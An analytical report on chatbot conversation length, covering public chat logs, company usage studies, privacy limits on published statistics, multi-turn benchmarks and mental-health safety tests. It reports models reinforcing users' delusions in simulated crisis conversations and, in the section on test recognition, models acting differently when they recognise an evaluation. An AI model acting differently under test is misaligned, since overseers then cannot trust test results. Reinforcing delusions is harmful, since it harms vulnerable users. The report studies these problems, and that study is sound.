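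ShareChat avoids this problem because people decided to publish their conversations only after having them. But it overrepresents conversations that people like to show others. OpenAI's moderation tool flags 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, so people may well hold back conversations that would embarrass them. The effect on length is less obvious, because a long conversation has more chances to contain something funny or impressive, but also something private, and fewer people will read it to the end.

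The first of these effects could explain most of the difference between the logs. Suppose conversations were like those in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, with the geometric shape from above, and the chance of sharing one was proportional to its number of turns. Shared conversations would then average 3.9 turns, compared with 1.9 for all conversations, which is already close to ShareChat's 4.62. ShareChat's higher mean is therefore weak evidence that people talk longer to commercial chatbots than to research ones. The comparison with InVivoGPT is better evidence, although it also depends on who agreed to take part.

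Some conversations also look shorter than they were because the record stops too early. The end of the logging period cuts off few conversations. In ShareChat, ChatGPT users took an average of 26 minutes to reply, excluding the longest 1% of delays. At that pace, a hundred turns take just under two days. WildChat covers more than two years, so only a tiny share of its hundred-turn conversations would still have been under way on its last day. The exceptions are threads that people return to for months, and the excluded delays would include many of the pauses in those threads. A shared link can also cut a conversation short at any point. If a user shares a conversation at turn 10 and continues it to turn 80, the public page may contain only the first ten turns.

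## Usage studies by the companies that run chatbots

The companies that run chatbots hold the complete logs, including conversations that nobody chose to share and threads that people return to for months. They have published a lot about what people use chatbots for, but very little about how long the conversations are. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three company studies, which cover about a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, 200,000 with Microsoft's Copilot and a million with ChatGPT. In all three, a language model matched conversations to work activities from O*NET, a US database of jobs and tasks. A conversation about a household budget would count once in such a study, whether it had one turn or a hundred.

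Microsoft took a similar approach to the workplace version of Copilot. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) classifies the work activities in 105,000 randomly sampled conversations, using a system that prevents staff from reading the text. Balayn et al. (2026) describe reporting on AI use in general as fragmented across research papers, marketing materials and other documents that answer different questions by different methods. For coding agents, Anthropic has published the typical number of turns per session, but for ordinary chat, most of the evidence on length has to come from methodological details in the companies' studies of other topics.

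### Anthropic's study of emotional conversations

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) comes closest to describing long personal conversations. Anthropic began with about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts over 13 days in April 2025. It removed those that mainly produced content, such as blog posts and stories. From the rest, it kept conversations in which people wanted personal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. It included role-play conversations only if they had at least four user messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the initial sample.

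That percentage counts every conversation once, whatever its length, so it could understate how much of Claude's work is emotional. If emotional conversations were three times as long as the others, they would contain about 8% of all turns. The percentage also leaves out stories, which may account for many of the longest conversations in the public logs.

Anthropic says that conversations with 50 or more user messages "were not the norm", but it doesn't say how many there were. That description would fit 0.1% of the 131,484 conversations (about 130) or 5% (about 6,600). In these long conversations, people worked through trauma and workplace conflicts, discussed whether AI is conscious, and collaborated on creative projects. Anthropic also noticed that longer counselling and coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship.

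The study also looked at whether people's mood changed during a conversation. A model rated the tone of user messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Anthropic then compared the first three messages with the last three, using only conversations with at least six user messages so that there was enough text to compare. On average, the tone was slightly more positive at the end. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) shows that the most common result was no change and that large swings in either direction were uncommon.

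This is useful evidence about conversations of moderate length, but weak evidence about the longest ones. The comparison covers all the user messages in a conversation that has six, 12% of them in one that has 50, and 3% in one that has 200. Someone who became very distressed around message 80 and had calmed down by message 198 would show no change.

The longest conversations would also barely affect the average. Suppose 1% of the conversations had 50 or more user messages, and mood fell by a full step in all of them, such as from neutral to negative. The average would drop by 0.005. A chart of all the results could reveal a large group of people whose mood got worse, but a group as small as 1% would be hard to see.

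Anthropic points out another problem, which affects conversations of any length. People may describe a problem at the start and then discuss it in more neutral language, so their tone can improve even if they feel no better. People can also sound happier as a false belief takes hold. Anthropic left delusions and extreme patterns of use out of the study, and called delusions a critical area for separate research.

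Anthropic argues that a few heavy users did not drive its results, because no type of emotional conversation averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample. But this measure ignores conversation length, so a person with one thread of 2,000 messages counts the same as a person who asked a single question. Random sampling also lowers the average. If the sample contained one in twenty of all conversations, a person who had twenty emotional conversations would contribute one on average. Anthropic did not analyse individual users, and its open questions include the emotional use of Claude by "power users", who have longer and deeper conversations.

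### What Clio records about each conversation

Anthropic did the study with Clio, a tool it now calls Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the tool works. It records several attributes of each conversation, called facets. An ordinary program counts the turns, while Claude identifies attributes that require reading, such as the topic. Claude summarises the topic in a sentence or two, and software groups conversations with similar summaries into clusters. Claude then names and describes each cluster and organises the clusters into broader categories.

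Analysts can sort the clusters by number of turns or see how conversation length varies within a cluster. Anthropic could therefore find out fairly easily which subjects lead to the longest conversations, which nobody appears to have done for the public logs. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a full run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, and counting turns is the cheapest part because it needs no language model. Their main findings concern tasks, languages and misuse.

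Clio's topic labels suit short conversations better than long ones. Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster, but Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. The proportion is probably higher among long conversations. If a conversation covers three unrelated topics, two of them may be missing from the results.

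### How OpenAI samples and reads messages

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues classified single messages rather than whole conversations because many people keep all their ChatGPT use in one long conversation that jumps between subjects. They gave the classifier up to ten earlier messages as context. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the same method for Signals, a series of usage statistics that OpenAI has kept updating since the study. The software also cuts each message to 5,000 characters.

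The classifier receives the ten previous messages, or five exchanges, so up to the sixth turn it has everything that came before except the ends of very long messages. At turn 200, it has ten of the 398 earlier messages, or 2.5%. It can identify that someone is now talking about their marriage, but not whether the conversation began with a question about spreadsheets or has been about the marriage for months. The results can therefore cover what people do late in long conversations, but not how those conversations developed.

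The 2025 study and Signals also sample messages differently. The study's researchers picked one message from each of a random set of conversations. Signals samples evenly from all messages, which gives long conversations much more weight. In the invented set of 1,000 conversations used earlier, 0.9% of messages sampled with the study's method would come from after the tenth turn, compared with 26% with the Signals method. Subjects that come up mostly in long conversations will therefore look more common in Signals than in the study. OpenAI acknowledges that the change in method causes some variation in the reported shares.

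Publishing both versions for the same month would help show how conversation length varies by topic. If a topic made up 2% of the sample under the first method and 4% under the second, it would come up mostly in conversations about twice as long as average. Comparing the 2025 study with Signals isn't a reliable way to learn this, because they cover different periods. It's also not entirely clear that the 2025 study used only one message per conversation. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, or about 1.4 each, although these figures may combine two separate samples.

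Signals also excludes users who say they are under 18, users who opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions may remove more long personal conversations than short practical ones, because someone who has written about an illness every evening for a year has more reason than most to opt out or delete the thread. OpenAI would have to compare the excluded and included groups to know.

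### The length table that Signals could include

The first release of Signals contained 16 tables that broke down messages by topic, age group, subscription type and several other characteristics, but not by conversation length or position within a conversation. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, extends the series to September 2026 and again covers topics, work use, regions and groups of users.

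The Signals sample is well suited to measuring conversation length because OpenAI draws 100,000 messages from each month, with every message equally likely to be included. If OpenAI recorded each message's position in its conversation, the share after the tenth turn would estimate how much of ChatGPT's use happens that late. The previous section's estimates of this share for the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M ranged from 1% to 15%, depending on the assumed shape of the distribution. In a monthly Signals sample, that range would be 1,000 to 15,000 messages.

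OpenAI's privacy protections would hardly affect such a table. Signals uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that adding or removing any one message changes them little. OpenAI's published formula, with its settings and a sample of 100,000, gives the noise a standard deviation of at most about 14 messages per count. Publishing one more table would raise this only slightly. A count of 1,000 late messages would be accurate to within a few percent, and even a count of 100 would be informative.

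OpenAI selects its 100,000 messages from billions, so two will rarely come from the same conversation. This weakens the possible objection that OpenAI's guarantee protects only single messages, while a long conversation contains hundreds from the same person. A table of message positions would also contain no topics, names or text.

### Heavy users and companion services

Even if emotional use is a small share of chatbot use overall, a few people may use chatbots this way very heavily. If one user in a thousand spent every evening talking to a chatbot about loneliness, the overall share would barely change, but those conversations could be most of that person's social contact. Anthropic cites research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that also found emotional use of ChatGPT to be rare. *Bowling with ChatGPT* criticises company studies for looking only at the whole population, and compares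 them to satellite images that show cities but not life on the streets.

OpenAI also found that emotional topics were more common in voice conversations. People who speak to a chatbot may take many short turns, so a voice conversation could have far more turns than a typed one with the same number of words. Anthropic studied only text conversations and warns that voice could change how common emotional use is and what it is like.

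Very long conversations are probably most common on products built for companionship. Anthropic expects that usage patterns on such platforms may be very different from those on Claude, which it trains to discourage romantic and sexual role-play. On the companion app Chai, 1.2% of conversations passed 500 messages (about 250 turns), which supports this. Of the two shapes used earlier for the English LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, the power law predicts more long conversations, but even it would have only 0.013% reach turn 250, about one-ninetieth of Chai's share.

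Part of this gap may come from the design of the apps. If an app keeps everything a user says to a character in one thread, that thread can become far longer than any of the user's threads in a general chatbot, even if they use both the same amount.

### Access for outside researchers

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups run studies with Anthropic Insights, which it believes is the first arrangement of its kind. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied about the same number from Claude Code. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and Anthropic sent back totals and descriptions of clusters, so nobody outside the company saw the conversations themselves.

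Researchers in the programme can also request the number of user messages in each conversation, so they could obtain length distributions for private conversations with Claude. Anthropic can review their work for privacy problems, confidential information, inaccuracies and details that would help people misuse Claude, but it can't block a finding for being inconvenient.

The early results Anthropic describes are about other subjects. The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The Oxford group found that certain kinds of behaviour tend to appear together. For example, users pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed.

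Conversation length could create some of these patterns by itself. Suppose Claude has a 5% chance of refusing at each turn, and the user separately has a 5% chance of complaining. In a two-turn conversation, each happens at least once about 10% of the time. In a twenty-turn conversation, each happens at least once about 64% of the time. If half of the conversations have two turns and half have twenty, both will occur in 21% of conversations, compared with the 14% expected from their overall rates. Refusals and complaints would then seem linked, although neither affects the other. The Oxford group had not finished its write-up when Anthropic described the results, and its analysis may account for conversation length.

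Outside researchers also have trouble checking that their questions work on long conversations. Anthropic's staff refine questions over several weeks, but repeating the privacy review for every version would have made the outside studies impractical. The researchers therefore tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read. Anthropic found that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

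Conversation length is probably part of the mismatch too. Most WildChat conversations have a single turn, and perhaps 1% of those in the later release reach turn ten, so a check of 100 random conversations would include about one that long. OpenAI also used WildChat to compare its classifiers with human judgments. A classifier could therefore do well in these checks and still make frequent mistakes at turn 80.

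The programme can't follow people over time either, because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. A researcher could find out how many conversations reached 50 messages that spring, but not whether the people in them had longer conversations a few months later.

### Combined datasets and donated histories

Other researchers are trying to study real use without relying on the companies. The AI Observatory, described in MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, combines 24,521 conversations, with 85,633 full turns, from seven existing datasets. Its founders include Anka Reuel and Shayne Longpre. Longpre argues that no single company report gives a complete account.

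That is an average of 3.5 turns, between the means for LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat. It depends on how many conversations come from each dataset, so it isn't an estimate for chatbot users in general. But researchers can examine the conversations and count the long ones, which they can't do with the companies' published totals.

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini conversations from 2,626 people in the United States who volunteered their chat histories for payment. They wrote more than 1.1 million prompts, an average of about 420 per person. The conversations come from people's ordinary accounts, so they can include the long threads that WildChat probably misses.

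The researchers then split conversations with more than ten prompts by topic, dividing them where consecutive prompts had few words in common, with an allowance for very short prompts. A thread with 300 prompts on forty subjects would become forty short conversations. Shorter conversations were left whole. This produced about 395,000 pieces, with an average of 2.8 prompts.

This is a reasonable choice for a study of how difficult chatbot replies are to understand, because the difficulty may depend on the subject, but it removes what a study of length would need to measure. Researchers could still use the original histories to compute a survival curve for each user as well as for all conversations, which they cannot do with WildChat or the company studies.

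### How minimum group sizes hide the longest conversations

Companies have good reasons not to publish private conversations. Tamkin and colleagues note that people give chatbots sensitive personal and business information, and that reading large numbers of distressing conversations can harm human reviewers. They add that competitors can learn about a company's customers from usage data.

Very long conversations are a privacy risk because they are rare. Suppose someone writes on a public forum that their conversation with Claude has passed 4,000 messages. If Anthropic published a table with a single conversation of that length, under the topic "ending a marriage", anyone who had seen the post could learn something private about its author. Anthropic's privacy standard therefore requires that released data contain no combination of attributes unique to one person. It must hold even against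 an adversary who can use any public information and the most capable AI models.

Anthropic Insights meets this standard partly by dropping any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. To see what this does to long conversations, suppose that the minimum is 100 conversations and that a sample of 250,000 follows the power law from the previous section:

| Group | Expected conversations | Large enough to publish? |
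|---|---|---|
| All with 50 or more turns | 316 | yes |
| 50 to 99 turns | 199 | yes |
| 100 to 199 turns | 73 | no |
| 200 or more turns | 44 | no |
| 50 or more turns, divided equally among ten topics | about 32 per topic | no |

A company could publish the number of long conversations, but not what they were about. The minimum number of accounts could remove even more groups, because a group of 120 conversations might come from only 30 people if heavy users had several long conversations each.

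Anthropic also combines some clusters that are too small to publish separately, so a rare subject can remain in the data but share a description with another subject. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even ones that could have serious consequences.

Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in response to a test by privacy researchers at Imperial College London. The researchers had two weeks to identify users from the outside groups' results. They identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In the example above, a minimum of 500 would remove every group in the table, including the one with all conversations of 50 or more turns.

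Larger samples would help. With ten times as many conversations, the group with 200 or more turns would grow from 44 to about 440, and each of the ten topics would have over 300 conversations of 50 or more turns. Anthropic began its study of emotional use with 4.5 million conversations, so samples of this size are possible. Privacy is therefore a good reason to withhold detailed descriptions of extreme conversations, but a weak reason to withhold a table of conversation lengths.

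Anthropic can also examine the long conversations internally. When it uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

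## Benchmarks and safety tests before release

Test designers choose how long their conversations are, so these lengths are easier to find than those of private conversations. Many well-known tests of chat models stop after a few turns. Some from 2026 continue for dozens of turns, but the longest mainly check whether a model remembers and follows instructions. Developers also simulate conversations with people in distress, but don't always publish the number of turns.

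### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks a model one question and one follow-up. Another language model grades the answers without comparing them to a reference answer. A successor, MT-Bench-101, covers 13 abilities in dialogues of up to six turns, according to *SEQUOR* (2026), which introduces a much longer benchmark. A model that loses track of conversations around turn ten could get full marks on both MT-Bench and MT-Bench-101.

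Chatbot Arena lets visitors decide how long each conversation lasts. A visitor writes a message, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor can vote as soon as one answer looks better. Visitors who can't decide may keep chatting until they can, or mark the models as tied or both bad. The 243,329 conversations that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns.

With that mean, at most 30% of the conversations reached a second turn and at most 3.3% reached a tenth. The true shares are probably much lower. If visitors were equally likely to stop after every turn, 23% of conversations would reach a second turn and about two in a million would reach a tenth.

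The voting rule also affects which conversations continue. When one opening answer is clearly better, the visitor has little reason to write again, so later turns probably come disproportionately from pairs of models whose opening answers were about equally good. The votes are good evidence about opening answers, which make up most of what visitors compare, but a model that began to contradict itself at turn 15 would lose almost no votes for it.

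### Benchmarks with dozens of turns

*TurnWise* (2026) measures how much a preceding conversation affects the quality of an answer. It takes questions from AlpacaEval, a single-turn test, and adds up to seven related exchanges before each one. Since the question stays the same, a worse answer after these exchanges must be due to the conversation.

*TurnWise* limits conversations to eight user turns so that differences in how well models handle long texts don't affect the scores. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the limit is cautious. At LMSYS-Chat-1M's average of 284 tokens per exchange, even a thirty-turn conversation has only about 8,500 tokens, or 4% of a 200,000-token context window. A user at turn 30 also experiences a model's problems with long texts and with multi-turn conversation at the same time.

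*SEQUOR* tests whether a model keeps following the user's instructions as they change during a conversation. Its conversations have 50 turns, but researchers can change the number. For example, a user might ask for short answers at the start and for answers without lists twenty turns later. The model gets no notice when it breaks an instruction and cannot revise its replies. Real users often complain, which may bring the model back to the instruction, so *SEQUOR* measures how well a model follows instructions without such help.

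*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) has the longest conversations of these benchmarks, with 209 Chinese-language tasks of 12 to 76 turns. It tests six skills, including remembering the user's conditions, working out what a word like "it" refers to and holding back from an action. The designers fixed the correct answers and scoring criteria before adding distractions such as unrelated topics, which let them separate the difficulty of a request from the length of the conversation around it.

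*Hy-MultiTurn* reports a score that gives partial credit and a strict accuracy that counts only replies that meet every requirement. The two can differ widely because tasks have about 30 criteria on average. A model that met each of 30 independent criteria 95% of the time would meet all of them in only 21% of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first on both measures among 22 model configurations, but other models led on some skills.

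| Benchmark | Turns, as published | Tokens at 284 per turn |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2 | about 570 |
| MT-Bench-101 | up to 6 | up to 1,700 |
| *TurnWise* | up to 8 | up to 2,300 |
| *SEQUOR* | 50, adjustable | about 14,200 |
| *Hy-MultiTurn* | 12 to 76 | 3,400 to 21,600 |

The two longest benchmarks are much longer than the dialogues in the open training datasets, most of which end within ten turns. But adding unrelated topics lengthens a conversation without making its subject more complicated. When someone discusses the same divorce for 76 turns, each message builds on earlier ones, and the model has to take most of the history into account. It can succeed at a task padded with other topics by finding the few relevant passages.

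Both benchmarks also mostly test requirements that a grader can check. A model that followed every instruction for 50 turns would score well even if it agreed with a user's increasingly strange beliefs. Other tests cover that risk, mostly in conversations that are shorter or whose length the developers haven't published.

### Replays and live conversations

Testers have two main ways to evaluate a model late in a conversation. In a replay, the tester gives the model a finished history that ends with a user message and grades only the next reply. In a live test, the model writes all the replies, and a person or simulated user responds to them. *TurnWise* uses replays in which a different model wrote the earlier replies, so every model it tests receives the same history.

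Replays take much less computation than live tests. To test turn 50, a replay needs one new reply, while a live test needs 50 replies and a simulated user to write the messages. At LMSYS-Chat-1M's average message lengths, the model would read about 14,000 tokens in the replay and 351,000 in the live test, because the software resends the whole conversation at every turn. Storing processed text between turns can reduce the repeated processing, but the model still has to write 50 times as much in the live test.

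The main disadvantage of a replay is that the tested model might never have produced that history. Suppose a user becomes convinced that a neighbour is spying on them because an older model kept agreeing. A newer model might have questioned the idea at turn 3, and the conversation would have gone differently. The replay tests how the newer model responds after the older model's mistakes, which is useful to know, but it gives little evidence of how often the newer model would make such mistakes itself.

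Developers replay conversations that have already gone wrong to test how a model continues them. In its GPT-5.1 system card of November 2025, OpenAI describes its offline tests as typically "very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models" and compares them to a worst case. Anthropic similarly tests whether Claude can change course in real conversations that have already drifted in a concerning direction.

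A model can do worse than its predecessor in replays that start after a conversation has drifted into bad behaviour, and still be safer in use. Suppose an old model drifts in 10% of long conversations and fails to recover in half of those, so 5% of long conversations end badly. A new model drifts in only 1% but fails to recover in 70% of those, so 0.7% end badly. The new model would recover in 30% of replays, compared with 50% for the old one, but would cause about one-seventh as many bad endings in use. Developers therefore need live tests to measure how often a model drifts, as well as replays to measure how often it recovers.

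Results from live tests are harder to compare across models because each conversation develops differently. One model may calm a simulated user at turn 2, while another provokes a crisis and then has to deal with it. Testers can partly solve this by giving every model the same set of simulated users and repeating the conversations.

### Mental-health tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers publish their safety test results in system cards, which accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes live tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which simulated users hold "extended conversations" with the model and respond to what it writes. OpenAI made these users realistic but adversarial and built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly.

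OpenAI's standard safety tests check only the final reply, but in its tests of "extended" conversations it scores every reply and reports the share that follow its policies. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. OpenAI says these tests can reveal problems that emerge only over long exchanges, but it doesn't give separate results for early and late replies or the number of turns, which could be ten or a hundred.

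The missing number matters because the same share of safe replies can describe very different conversations. If 99% of replies are safe and failures occur at random, 90% of ten-turn conversations contain no failure, but only 61% of fifty-turn conversations and 13% of two-hundred-turn ones. The distribution of failures matters too. In fifty-turn conversations, a model scores 98% if it fails only on the last reply of each conversation, or if it gives ten bad replies in every tenth conversation and none in the rest.

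OpenAI could distinguish these cases by publishing the share of safe replies at each turn and the share of conversations without any failure. It already scores each reply, so this would need no new conversations. A chart of safety by turn could still mislead. If the simulated users who calm down leave early, the later turns will contain mostly the hardest cases, and safety will appear to fall even if the model's behavior stays the same.

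OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, again includes the simulated conversations and adds a new test called MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, while people also ask about everyday stress or how to support someone they know. MentalHealthBench's wider range of subjects matters for long conversations because many of them may never contain an obvious emergency.

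OpenAI also reports results on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, but believes current models are close to the highest score the test can reliably measure. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3, only 1.8 points above GPT-5.5. OpenAI adjusts these scores for the length of the final reply, not the length of the conversation before it, because a longer reply has more chances to meet the grading criteria.

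Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports single-turn and multi-turn results separately. In single-turn tests, the model gave slightly fewer harmless replies than Opus 5. In multi-turn tests, it did better on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations, and about the same on mental health. A single combined score would have hidden these differences. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that assesses technology for families, likewise warns that strong single-turn performance can hide failures over several turns.

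A "multi-turn" test can have any number of turns from two up. In Anthropic's earlier multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to the newer models acknowledging users' beliefs without reinforcing them. A model could improve that much at turn 5 but less at turn 50.

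### Outside tests of delusions and mental-health crises

In the largest independent test, published in August 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models from eight or more companies. The conversations contain over a million messages, so they average about 20 messages, or ten turns.

Transluce used 157 simulated users, many of them difficult cases, and averaged about four conversations between each user and each model version. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots, which Transluce used to make the simulations more realistic. Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

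The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models also almost never endorsed suicide, but some still helped with creative writing when details suggested that the story was about the user's own death. These results show an improvement in conversations of about ten turns, but Anthropic's study of emotional conversations found people using threads of 50 or more messages to work through trauma.

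Transluce has released the transcripts, so other researchers can measure how the behaviour changes within a conversation. It has also released data on how real users discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Both releases make the test much easier to check for gaps than a system card that reports only overall percentages.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) runs conversations to twenty turns but uses far fewer of them than Transluce's 50,000. The study ran 14 scenarios on GPT-5 and GPT-4o, both in the ChatGPT app and through the API, which developers use to build their own products. Two research assistants graded the replies, which numbered 280 per model and setting, or 1,120 in all. If both assistants read every reply, they made 2,240 gradings. Grading 50,000 conversations this way would be impractical.

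The study also found that the same API model behaved in the opposite way when retested two months later. Developers can change a model without changing its name, so a long test that takes months to design and grade may describe a version that people no longer use.

Both outside tests also compared the API with the apps. This matters for long conversations because apps may add their own instructions, safety features or memory, so a model can receive different text in an app than through the API. Transluce found that the apps displayed links to sources of help but were otherwise not generally safer than the API.

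### When models recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this in its automated behavioural audits, using tools that read the model's internal activity, after which a judge scores each transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, the judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5.

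As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it made the model more careful, the tests would overstate how safe the model is in real use. The 43% figure covers audits in general and may be different for conversations about mental health.

Longer tests could make the problem worse, since each simulated message gives the model another chance to detect something artificial. In the customer-service study, experts read 50 simulated chats mixed with 50 real ones and identified 70% of the simulated chats. A model reading the same messages might do as well or better. Unlike live tests, replays of real conversations avoid artificial user messages, but the model may still detect that it would not have written the earlier replies.

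### A simulation with an eight-turn limit

The customer-service study *Screen Before You Serve* shows how a test can have longer conversations than typical use and still miss the longest ones. It describes how the bank Nubank tests a chatbot that helps customers with their cards. A simulator called Snowglobe generates customers, each with a problem and a writing style. It also generates fake results for the chatbot's lookups, so the test never touches real accounts. A chat ends when the customer reaches their goal, the goal looks unreachable or the chat hits a limit.

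Nubank compared 1,000 simulated chats with 4,000 real ones:

| | Real chats | Simulated chats |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of user turns | 3 | 6 |
| At most 2 user turns | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| 6 or more | 24.0% | 55.0% |
| 8 or more | 10.6% | 25.2% |
| 10 or more | about 5% | none |
| At least 200 words from the user | 0.1% | 14.9% |

The published shares imply that between 5% and 10.6% of real chats went past the simulation's limit of eight user turns. Chats with ten or more user turns, which the simulation missed, must contain at least 12% of all the messages that real customers sent. This minimum assumes that none of those chats went past ten user turns, so the share would be higher if any did.

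The simulated users wrote so much that their chats contain more words than real ones. A developer who checked only the amount of text would wrongly conclude that the simulation covered the longest chats. When a customer sends twelve messages of four words each, the chatbot has to piece together the problem and remember which details it has already asked for. A customer who explains everything in a few paragraphs doesn't test those abilities in the same way.

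A higher limit would help only if the simulated customers had a reason to keep writing, such as a card that still hasn't arrived two days later. The designers would also have to make more simulated customers leave early, because 24.3% of real customers sent just one message.

The test was still useful to Nubank. It correctly identified the best and worst of four versions of an earlier chatbot, although it swapped the two in between. Simulated and real failure scores had a correlation of 0.74, but with only four versions, that could easily arise by chance. A live trial provided stronger evidence, after Nubank used over 16,000 simulated chats to compare possible replacements for the model behind its newer chatbot. With real customers, the chosen model raised the share of cases resolved without a request for human help by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

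A trial with real customers has no eight-turn limit, so it includes long chats in their natural proportion. But worse results in long chats can have little effect on the overall average. If the new model's resolution rate had been 20 percentage points lower in the longest 5% of chats, the average would have fallen by only one point, and the trial would still have shown a large gain. Nubank would have to report the results by chat length to rule this out.

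### Reasons to keep tests short

One advantage of short tests is speed, which lets developers check each of the many versions of a model they compare during training. At Nubank, a batch of 100 simulated chats took less than ten minutes on average. The newer chatbot, which Nubank developed with the help of simulation, took 4.4 days per version, compared with 21.2 for the older one. Slower tests would have reduced that time saving.

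Testing long conversations is more practical when software can play the user and grade the replies. If a model fails in 1% of long conversations, a developer needs about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At Nubank's pace per turn, 300 conversations of fifty turns would take roughly four hours, which is too slow to repeat after every small change but practical once before a release. Collecting them from ordinary use would take far more data. Based on the earlier estimates for the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a random sample would need between 60,000 and more than a million conversations to include 300 that reached turn 20.

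Short tests are also easier to reproduce. Chiang and colleagues say that fixed questions with known answers remain the most common way to evaluate models partly because they are "inexpensive and reproducible". In a live conversation, a small difference in the first reply can change the rest of it, so two runs with the same model may have little in common after twenty turns. Testers can average over many runs, but they need more conversations to detect the same difference between two models.

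The reliability of the judges is a more serious problem. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues had a language model judge 48,540 simulated conversations. The model agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed, so by their standard it was wrong in about one case out of six. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, which implies that guessing would have produced agreement about half the time.

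Errors like these add up in longer conversations. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies will flag at least one reply in 39% of safe fifty-turn conversations. Some failures also depend on the whole history, such as a gradual shift from helping with a story to treating it as real. The InterMT dataset paper found that language models agreed with people less often on whole conversations than on single turns. A developer might reasonably trust a good ten-turn test more than a fifty-turn test with an unreliable judge.

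Most conversations are short, so short tests cover most of what users experience. That is a good reason to use them to measure general quality. It is a weaker reason to rely on them for rare but serious harm, because even a small share of long conversations can involve many people on a large service. OpenAI says more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them had a conversation of fifty turns or more about a mental-health problem, that would be more than 100,000 people a week.

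## What experiments show as conversations get longer

Long conversations contain more text and more of the model's own mistakes than short ones, and they often cover different subjects, so the number of turns is not necessarily why a model does badly late in a conversation. Some experiments change only one of these factors at a time. They suggest that a high turn count does little harm by itself, at least in simple tasks, and that the content of the earlier turns matters more.

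### Four ways length could matter

Training data contain few late replies. SmolTalk, for example, has almost no fifth replies. If what a model learns from early replies does not carry over to later ones, its replies will get worse as a conversation gets longer, even if the conversation has gone well so far.

A model's mistakes also stay in the conversation as input for its later replies. Language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, so a history full of errors may make further errors more likely.

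Early instructions may lose influence as other text builds up. At LMSYS-Chat-1M's average message lengths, a 100-token system prompt makes up 59% of the input for the first reply but 0.7% after fifty exchanges. Those tokens can still strongly affect the reply, so their share of the input is only a rough guide to their influence.

The topic or the model's role can also shift gradually. A user who wants help with a novel may start talking to one of its characters, and later ask that character for advice about the user's own life. Each message changes little, but by turn 60 the model may write things it would not have written at turn 1.

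These explanations predict different results. If the cause is too little training on long conversations, performance should drop even in conversations without mistakes. If the cause is earlier mistakes, they should do harm in conversations of any length. If early instructions have lost influence, repeating them should help. If the cause is a gradual shift, it should be stronger with some subjects than with others.

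### How errors can compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed mathematically how small errors can add up over many steps in programs that learn a task by copying an expert, such as a skilled player of a racing game.

Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability e at each step, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. A mistake may take the car off the track, where the expert never went, so the examples don't show how to get back. In the worst case, every later step then goes wrong too. If each bad step costs 1, a first mistake at step t of T costs up to T − t + 1. Adding this up over all the steps gives:

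extra cost ≤ e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2

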